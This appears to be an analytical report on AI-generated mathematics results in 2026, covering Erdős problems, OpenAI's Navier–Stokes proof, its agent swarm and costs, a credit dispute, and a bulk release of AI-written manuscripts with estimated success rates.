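Tao also started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the problems. It sorts the contributions into categories because they range from literature searches and formal versions of human proofs to new solutions. Jiang and colleagues count problems separately from entries, since one problem can have several entries.

By January, Tao had observed that solutions AI found alone were usually short and followed a standard technique, while other results adapted an existing proof. On harder problems, he noted, people usually planned the overall strategy and the model supplied calculations or pieces of the argument. According to The Decoder, Tao thinks this pattern is partly a selection effect, because people can easily run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have simple answers.

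Even an "autonomous" solution can involve a good deal of human work. Feng and colleagues give that label to the solution of Problem 728, for which GPT-5.2 Pro may have supplied every mathematical step. Barreto and Price, who had been trying problems in batches, obtained the solution from the model in January 2026. They had learned that it made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Barreto then used Harmonic's Aristotle to check the proof formally, and another member of the site had ChatGPT write it up. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

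### Tests that count every attempt

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The 353 were formal statements in Lean, and some covered only part of a problem, or a variant of it. Adamczewski and Bloom find that the nine successes involve seven numbered problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. If each attempt cost $300, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success.

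Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed a test to answer Tao's complaints. Epoch AI had found no way to learn how many people had made earlier attempts, which problems they had tried, what scaffolds they had used or how much they had spent. Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures in advance, mainly for their interest and difficulty. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget and no human guidance, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

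A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. That comes to about $10,000 per success. In further attempts with varying budgets and settings, Astra raised its total to five. These attempts also show how unevenly success was distributed:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
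| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Across all attempts, Astra's computing cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. The six proofs for Problem 74, taken alone, would make it seem much less expensive and more reliable. Repeated attempts clearly helped on Problems 1, 548 and 571, but two to five attempts at each of the 56 others settled none of them. Astra's mathematical ability may be higher than these results suggest, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

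The five results are much more substantial than Aletheia's four. Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, and in a set of n of them, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. Tao's January estimate described AI systems that could solve the easiest problems. By September, one system could solve 3% of a list chosen for difficulty, with a single attempt at each problem.

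### The unit distance conjecture

The best-known solution came a few months earlier, on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 and for which he later offered $500. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points the maximum is seven (Understanding AI, *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*), but exact answers soon become too complicated to find as n grows.

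For large n, a row of n points gives n − 1 pairs one unit apart, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős believed this had to happen in every arrangement. For infinitely many n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

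*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the construction works. Points in the plane can be treated as complex numbers, and adding a number of length 1 to a point moves it exactly one unit. If a grid contains many numbers of length 1, each of them pairs nearly every point with another point one unit away. The model replaced the ordinary grid with a series of number systems that contain far more numbers of length 1. It then took a bounded piece of each many-dimensional system and projected it onto the plane. Existing theorems in algebraic number theory guarantee that suitable systems exist.

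#### The prompt

OpenAI's announcement does not include the prompt. According to Scientific American, the team asked the model whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation. The exact wording matters because most experts believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. His first hint for this one is to look for a counterexample, which he had never thought to do. Asking the model for a disproof, rather than whether the conjecture was true, would have given it that hint.

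OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning. The number theorist Arul Shankar noted that the model spent most of its effort on building a counterexample and tried ideas from many areas before one worked. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote *Remarks*, believes that a suitable group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group. One co-author, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size and made no progress.

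#### Computing and other problems tried

OpenAI said the model was general-purpose, with no training specifically for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. After checking the proof, the company measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published a chart. The announcement's text gives no figure for the compute used in the original run.

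Outside evidence suggests the successful run was cheap. Dmitry Rybin estimates that it cost under $100. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* relays Gowers's report that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. But by then the conjecture was known to be false, and it is unclear how much of that knowledge Ma's prompt contained.

OpenAI says that it tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but not how many, or how often the model failed, so the cost of the whole search is unclear. Trying each of the roughly 650 open problems once, at $100 per attempt, would have cost about $65,000. *Remarks* says that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", which rules out a long exchange with human advisers but doesn't show how many other attempts OpenAI made. Wood warns that the result doesn't show all the times AI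 has claimed a proof and been wrong. Rybin puts GPT-5.5 Pro's chance of solving a minor open problem in one attempt at about 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

#### The nine mathematicians

OpenAI said that a group of outside mathematicians had checked the proof. The nine *Remarks* authors had different roles, though news reports often credit all of them with verifying it. Sawhney and Sellke asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Gowers writes that he lacks the background to assess it in detail and comments mainly on what the result means for AI. Before these mathematicians published their comments, people had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

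The stronger evidence is the complete proof that Alon and colleagues give in *Remarks*. It is simpler and somewhat more general than the model's, partly because of an idea Sawin had after reading the original. It is only a few pages long, and a reader with one or two graduate courses in algebraic number theory can check it.

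## The Navier–Stokes solution, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI gave a fairly full account of how it reached the result, though it had disclosed little about the computing behind its earlier unit distance proof. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem together. The effort began with a rumour about two mathematicians who were using OpenAI's products for closely related work. One of them publicly questioned whether that work had helped OpenAI's model.

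### The problem and the theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid such as water. They treat the fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. If u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0.

The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The viscous term, νΔu, evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels, and the second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Most of the difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, because the velocity appears in it twice, which allows a flow to intensify itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether viscosity always keeps this under control. If it doesn't, a flow that starts smooth can reach unbounded speed in finite time, which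 they call a singularity or blow-up.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official statement of the problem, which requires a proof of any one of four alternatives. In A and B, smooth solutions always exist without an outside force, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). In C and D, a solution breaks down, and the solver may choose a smooth outside force as well as the starting motion. Someone could therefore prove C and leave open what happens without a force.

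OpenAI proved C and D. Its *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* shows that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force can take a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time, and the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded.

Any flow satisfies the equations if one defines f as the force that makes them balance, so the hard part is finding a flow that blows up while f stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a thin spinning column in which fluid spirals towards the axis and flows out upwards and downwards. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), while the speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 0.01. When τ falls by a factor of a million, the speed rises about a thousandfold and the column's volume falls about a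 billionfold. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the column's energy falls about a thousandfold even though the speed grows without bound.

The column also has to join the calmer fluid outside it. A simple join would need an infinite outside force in the ring where they meet, so OpenAI's construction adds small oscillating pulses there. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the surrounding flow amplifies it, and viscosity eventually damps it. In the meantime, the pulses redistribute just enough momentum within the fluid to cancel the infinite part of the force.

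The written proof runs to about 165 pages. OpenAI released a Lean version with it, and many specialists could compare the formal statement in that version with the official wording of the problem. The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the process for assigning credit as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI said it did not plan to claim the prize.

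### How OpenAI organised the agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The company had been training a new model since 28 August and found it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, after hearing that two Millennium problems had been solved, its researchers launched agents on all six that were officially still open and on a few other important problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message other agents in their group.

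The researchers gave alternatives A and B to some groups and C and D to others. A group working on C therefore did not have to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Making that decision can be a large part of the difficulty, as it was for the unit distance conjecture. But the assignment was not a hint in the usual sense, because the researchers assigned groups to both sides and did not need to know which was right.

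The researchers also set the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and found a blow-up that needed no outside force. This persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

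The groups were meant to explore different approaches. Later, the researchers used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, had received ideas collected this way. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz reports that OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared the researchers to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups".

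The agents completed their proof on Saturday 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Since the Euler solution had taken about 50 hours, the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes probably lasted no more than about 38 hours. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, that would be 380,000 agent-hours, or 76 times the 5,000 used for the Euler result. The true ratio could be quite different, because OpenAI does not say when the group reached its full size.

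By this account, the mathematics in the follow-up prompts came from the agents, and the researchers directed the work much as the head of a large research group would. They chose the Euler equations as a stepping stone, decided which problem deserved more resources and made sure that useful ideas spread. Starting with Euler was conventional, since specialists often study the two sets of equations in parallel, but it seems to have mattered a great deal. The unit distance proof needed no such direction once the model was running, according to the mathematicians who studied it.

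The run is hard to turn into a success rate because the agents shared their work, so pass@k does not apply, and because OpenAI reported only one run. Nobody outside the company knows whether a second run would have succeeded, or whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

### The cost at public prices

Across all problems, the agents produced about 300 billion output tokens. In a blog post, Simon Willison (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026) calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which works out at $50 per million tokens. The same price gives a figure for Navier–Stokes alone:

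| | Messages between agents | Output tokens | Cost at Astra's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 4.9 million | about 300 billion | $15 million |
| Navier–Stokes | 2.7 million | about 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| The rest | 2.2 million | about 170 billion | $8.5 million |

The Navier–Stokes work accounts for 55% of the messages but only 43% of the tokens. Its agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of their output was presumably reasoning and code that the other agents never read.

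The true cost may be well above or below $6.5 million. The internal model was not on sale, and a more capable model may cost more per token to run than Astra. But a public price normally includes a profit margin, which OpenAI doesn't pay to itself. The calculation also leaves out input tokens, the text a model reads before it answers. Thousands of agents reading one another's messages, long proofs and web pages could add substantially to the cost. Training the model and paying the researchers are also excluded. It is unclear whether the 130 billion tokens include Astra's 17 hours of work in Lean.

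OpenAI has given cost figures of the same order of magnitude. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", and OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million. At $6.5 million, the proof cost about 150 times as much as each of the Erdős conjectures that Astra settled in Epoch AI's tests.

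The $6.5 million is roughly what the computing would have cost a laboratory that already knew which Millennium problem to work on. OpenAI didn't know this in advance, so the $15 million, which also covers the Euler result, is the better estimate of what it spent to identify the problem and solve it.

### What the rumour was worth

A rumour of an unpublished solution is similar to the hint that helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets, because it suggests that there is something to find. If the researchers fully believed that AI had solved two of the six open Millennium problems, but had no idea which two, they would give each problem a one-in-three chance of being within reach of current models. A week earlier, 1% or 2% might have seemed a generous estimate for a problem that had resisted experts for decades. The higher figure makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on computing,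 even though the rumour contains no mathematics. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

This rumour was also false. The two mathematicians behind it, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had solved problems close to Navier–Stokes but no Millennium problem. The rumour still led OpenAI to take a gamble that succeeded. Its new model was another reason to try, and the company might well have tested it on these problems eventually, but it did so at that time because of the rumour.

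The rumour may also have influenced OpenAI's choice of problem. OpenAI says the version it heard on 1 September concerned two Millennium problems, and that it decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of its own Euler result. By 6 September, however, it believed "from the rumor" that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes. A public version, in which Claude had solved Navier–Stokes, reached 3.4 million views over a weekend, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*. If OpenAI's researchers had already heard a version naming Navier–Stokes when they moved the agents, they had two reasons to favour that problem, and the published account gives no way to tell how much each one mattered.

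OpenAI reported no solution to the other five Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude solved soon afterwards. One success in six is a much clearer denominator than most laboratories give, but it is not quite a success rate because the researchers took agents off the other five problems after perhaps two days. OpenAI also did not list the "few other high-impact problems" or say how many easier problems it had set. Those problems and the abandoned Millennium problems used more tokens in total than Navier–Stokes did.

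### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for most of a year with Claude and Codex, which mainly ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They built on a method by the Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao (2026) outlines in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The method starts with a smooth flow and the force that sustains it, then adds a rapidly varying correction that changes the flow considerably but needs very little extra force. Repeating this at ever finer scales can make the flow blow up. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work on the Euler equations, the combined force had been too rough to meet the standard of the prize problem.

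Buckmaster and Alpöge made their breakthrough on 15 August 2026, and by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They then began rewriting the AI-generated proof, which they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". OpenAI contacted them on 6 September, after finishing its own proof, and proposed a joint announcement. The talks went badly, and the pair published their unpolished papers just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Tao wrote that their method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes, so the prize problem might have been solved soon even without OpenAI's proof.

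Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from the pair's work, and whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions, which held all their drafts. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but OpenAI did not answer his question about training. OpenAI then said publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely".

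These statements are compatible, because a model can be trained on a document without opening it during a run. De-identifying data removes names and other personal details but would leave a mathematical idea intact. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. None of this establishes whether the pair's drafts entered the training data. The dates allow it, since OpenAI began training the new model almost two weeks after their breakthrough.

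The proofs themselves are better evidence. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's September result needed one, so the agents could not simply have copied it. The Navier–Stokes construction also differs from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layered method, which uses fine corrections to make the flow singular. In OpenAI's proof, the spinning column produces the singularity, and the fine pulses keep the outside force smooth.

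The two approaches are also similar in that both use a smooth outside force and structures at ever finer scales. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom OpenAI's paper does not mention in its account of previous work. But those two had published their ideas, and the agents could read a copy of the internet. The official statement also allows an outside force in alternatives C and D, so a group assigned either of them already had that option. The similarities could therefore have arisen without access to anyone's private drafts.

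Training on the drafts could still have made the model better at problems of this kind, even if its proof is different. OpenAI could test this by searching its training data for the drafts, or by repeating the run with a model that had never seen data from the pair's accounts. Without such a test, the drafts seem unlikely to have been the main reason for OpenAI's success, but outsiders have to take the company's word for much of this. The rumour's influence is not in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "curious if ours could do it too".

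The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pushed to exclude Alpöge from authorship because he worked for Anthropic. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark. TNW could not verify either account of the private conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had been first to prove blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

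### Blow-up without an outside force

Ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a stronger theorem than OpenAI's. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they had proved finite-time blow-up for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, so the singularity comes from the fluid's starting motion alone. This proof also has a Lean version. The result is stronger because it also proves blow-up for the problem that allows a force, since that force can be zero, while OpenAI's proof depends on a carefully designed force.

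Their proof follows an approach that specialists had thought might work. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blow-up without a force for the Euler equations, in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026). OpenAI had reported an unforced Euler result in September, so the Navier–Stokes theorem was the larger advance.

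Tao describes the Euler proof as readable, but thinks the Navier–Stokes paper needs more work before it is a properly written proof. Both works relied heavily on AI. He gives no figures in his post for the computing or the number of attempts, so one cannot compare their cost with the millions of dollars OpenAI spent.

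## OpenAI's release of 372 results, October 2026

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released hundreds of further results from the same internal model. Nearly every result was the work of a single agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof came from a group of about 10,000. The release consists of 722 manuscripts in a public repository. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot that spends longer on each question.

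News reports differ on how many results came from one agent and one prompt. Dent (2026) writes "most" in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, while Slashdot (2026) writes "almost all" in *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*. If "most" is the right description, a hundred or more of the 372 results could be exceptions.

Most of the 372 results are general proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them. A search like AlphaEvolve's needs an object to score, such as a counterexample, so it could not have produced most of the results.

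### From 372 results to a success rate

The 372 results are 9.3% of 4,000. In January, Tao put the success rate of AI tools on Erdős problems, a different list, at one or two per cent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims 63% of the 372 results fully solve the problem the model was given and another 27% solve special cases, which leaves about 10% for other kinds of progress.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
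|---|---|---|
| Any of the 372 results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A special case only | about 100 | 2.5% |
| A complete Lean certificate, if 42% of the 372 have one | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is the least certain. Leech and colleagues write that 42% of the results come with a complete Lean certificate, but this percentage probably describes manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's count as 300 main results formalised out of 719 manuscripts, which is also 42%. The share of the 372 groups with a complete certificate could be higher or lower.

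A group can also contain more than one solved problem. The Unique Games Conjecture group includes theorems on Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, two optimisation problems that a list might well have counted separately. If every manuscript had solved its own problem from the list, the rate would be 18%. That is surely too high, since some manuscripts only supply steps for others, but it shows why Jiang and colleagues warned against calling 372 in 4,000 a success rate.

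Counting only full solutions would exclude the most celebrated result in the release, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

### The earlier 45%

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, linking to a post by Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI. They do not explain in their summary which problems the 45% covered or what counted as solving one, so the two rates may not measure the same thing.

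The gap most likely comes from the choice of problems. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 problems were as easy for the model as those behind the earlier figure, and it again solved 45% of them. Those would account for 180 of the 372 results. The other 192 would come from the 3,600 harder problems, a rate of about 5%. The overall rate would then be lower without any change in the model's ability. The earlier test may also have allowed more attempts or more compute per problem, or counted partial progress more generously. Grouping related solutions lowers the October rate slightly, but even the 18% above is far below 45%.

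The success rate may have been much lower for the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026, which came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. A user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. If OpenAI made 500 attempts at that price, it spent about $100,000, or $10,000 per result.

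### Choosing the problems and judging the answers

OpenAI's October announcement does not explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues describe them as major open problems and report that 90 of the solved ones are among the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important. If the model attempted all 500, it solved 18% of them and about 8% of the other 3,500.

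This is surprising, because more people have usually tried and failed to solve important problems. Perhaps OpenAI spent more effort on them. Partial progress is also more likely to seem worth publishing on a famous problem than on an obscure one, so part of the difference could come from what OpenAI counted as a result.

The announcement also does not identify who decided which outputs were successes. If 9% of the 4,000 outputs were correct, a grader that accepted 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones would pass 324 correct outputs and 364 wrong ones. OpenAI's screening was probably much better, since Lean had accepted the main results of 300 manuscripts within days of the release. For the other manuscripts, readers initially had to rely on a selection process that the announcement did not describe.

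OpenAI consulted a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI says they advised on how to publish the results, and does not claim that they refereed the proofs.

### What a single prompt leaves out

A single prompt can produce an argument, but people or other software still have to recognise that it is correct, turn it into a paper, connect it to earlier work and formalise it. In August, OpenAI said that people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the arguments, and that the model then wrote each proof in Lean. In its October announcement, OpenAI did not describe how this work was divided, but it promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

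It is also unclear whether the three hours include any of this later work, and they may well not. GPT-6 Astra had needed 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, and formalising even a shorter paper could take longer than finding the argument.

The prompts may also contain hints. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of the model's reasoning. Readers cannot check the prompts for the other 362 results for hints.

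A result from "one prompt" may also have taken more than one attempt. OpenAI's announcement mentions statistics on the number of problems attempted but not on the number of attempts at each. If the company sent the same prompt ten times and kept the one answer that worked, it could still accurately say that the result came from a single prompt to a single agent. The 9% would then be a pass@10 rate, and the chance of success on one attempt would be lower.

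### Withdrawn and repaired manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than a day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about Weil classes, which are a test case for the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem.

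By 10 October, the repository's history also listed 14 repaired manuscripts, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. The 17 manuscripts together make up 2.4% of the original 722. If all 17 were among the 422 without a formalised main result, the rate for that group was 4%.

These rates cover only four days of reading, so they are better treated as minimums. Some of the papers are well over a hundred pages long, and perhaps only a few people in the world can referee them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, points out that OpenAI warned in its own repository notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

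The sign error also shows how mistakes can spread when a model builds on its own unpublished results. A 62-page paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other papers from the same release, which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. If either of those fails, this proof fails too, even if the paper itself contains no mistake.

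Lean prevents errors of this kind in the results it covers if the formal statement is the intended one. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements were the intended ones for the release as a whole. Even this check takes specialists from many fields, because there are 300 main results.

### The zero-free strip

The best-known result in the release did not come from the standard procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns 0, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, so they lie in a vertical strip on a graph. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line of that strip, where the real part is 1/2.

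Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions get narrower further up. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros in the strip have a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, there are none below 1/8 either, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

The theorem shows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new limit on the error is about 10²¹. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the error would be only about 10¹². The same 199-page paper covers all Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that had been an obstacle in number theory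 for decades.

According to TechSpot, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human author would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for the theorem. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who was surprised that anyone could prove such a strong step without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The ideas may be less novel than the theorem. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes and similar numbers.

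The formal check is unusually easy to trust. The statement is nine lines of Lean and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for error in translating the statement into Lean. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

OpenAI has said that the usual procedure did not produce this result. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. That seems likely, but the result could also have needed several agents, more prompts or more human direction.

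The published average may limit how much computing the zeta paper could have used. If the average is a mean over all 372 results, they took about 1,116 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking in total, and the zeta paper cannot have taken more than that. If OpenAI left out the exceptions or meant a typical result, it sets no limit. Either way, the paper is poor evidence of what one agent can do with one prompt, although it is the result many people will remember from the release.

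It held the record for about six weeks. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls a November dinner at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the full hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson cited the zero-free strip as a reason not to be so sure. He woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

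### Three hours of thinking and 130 billion tokens

Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking uses 1 million to 20 million tokens, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or 6,500 to 130,000 times as many.

The range is wide because of the conversion. One million tokens in three hours is about 93 per second, which a single chain of reasoning could plausibly produce. Twenty million tokens in the same time is about 1,850 per second, which would probably require many chains running in parallel. If a product does this for every question, "one agent" could include a lot of parallel sampling.

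Even so, the whole October search may have been cheaper than the one on Navier–Stokes:

| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One October result | 1 to 20 million | $100 to $1,000 |
| All 372 results | 0.4 to 7.4 billion | $37,000 to $372,000 |
| All 4,000 problems, if failures cost as much as successes | 4 to 80 billion | $0.4 million to $4 million |
| Navier–Stokes | about 130 billion | about $6.5 million |

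The third row is the better basis for estimating cost per result because it includes the failures. Dividing it by the 372 successes gives about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The actual cost could be higher, because OpenAI's average covers only the attempts that produced results, and an agent that never finds a proof may run until it reaches a limit.

The comparison does support the conclusion that, with essentially the same model, hundreds of open problems needed only a tiny fraction of the computing that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes. These problems did not require thousands of agents and millions of dollars, although the September announcement alone might have suggested that new mathematics of this quality did.

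The release is much weaker evidence about what Navier–Stokes required. The 372 problems were all solved in a short run, so their average cost is low partly because it excludes harder problems. The swarm may have been wasteful, or it may have been the only way to reach the Navier–Stokes proof. To find out, OpenAI could give the problem to a single agent 100 times, for three hours each, without access to the published proof. This would cost at most about $100,000 at these rates. Conversely, OpenAI could take a random sample of the unsolved October problems and spend a hundred times as much on each.

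### The Unique Games Conjecture

One problem in the release concerns how hard it is to satisfy many simple constraints at once. Suppose that each of many variables takes a whole number from 0 to 9, and each constraint fixes the difference between two of them, such as "y is 3 more than x", with values wrapping around to 0 after 9. Each value of x then allows exactly one value of y, which is why computer scientists call the problem a unique game.

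If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find. Choosing a value for one variable determines the values of all the variables connected to it, so one can try each value in turn until there is no contradiction. When only 99% of the constraints can hold, this method fails because a single bad constraint spoils every value that follows from it. In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard even to tell games in which 99% of the constraints can hold from games in which at most 1% can. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most experts think is impossible.

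OpenAI's model proved the conjecture. Its theorem gives an efficient procedure for turning any formula in 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a unique game. If the formula has a solution, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's constraints can hold at once, and if it has none, at most a fraction δ can. The procedure works for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2.

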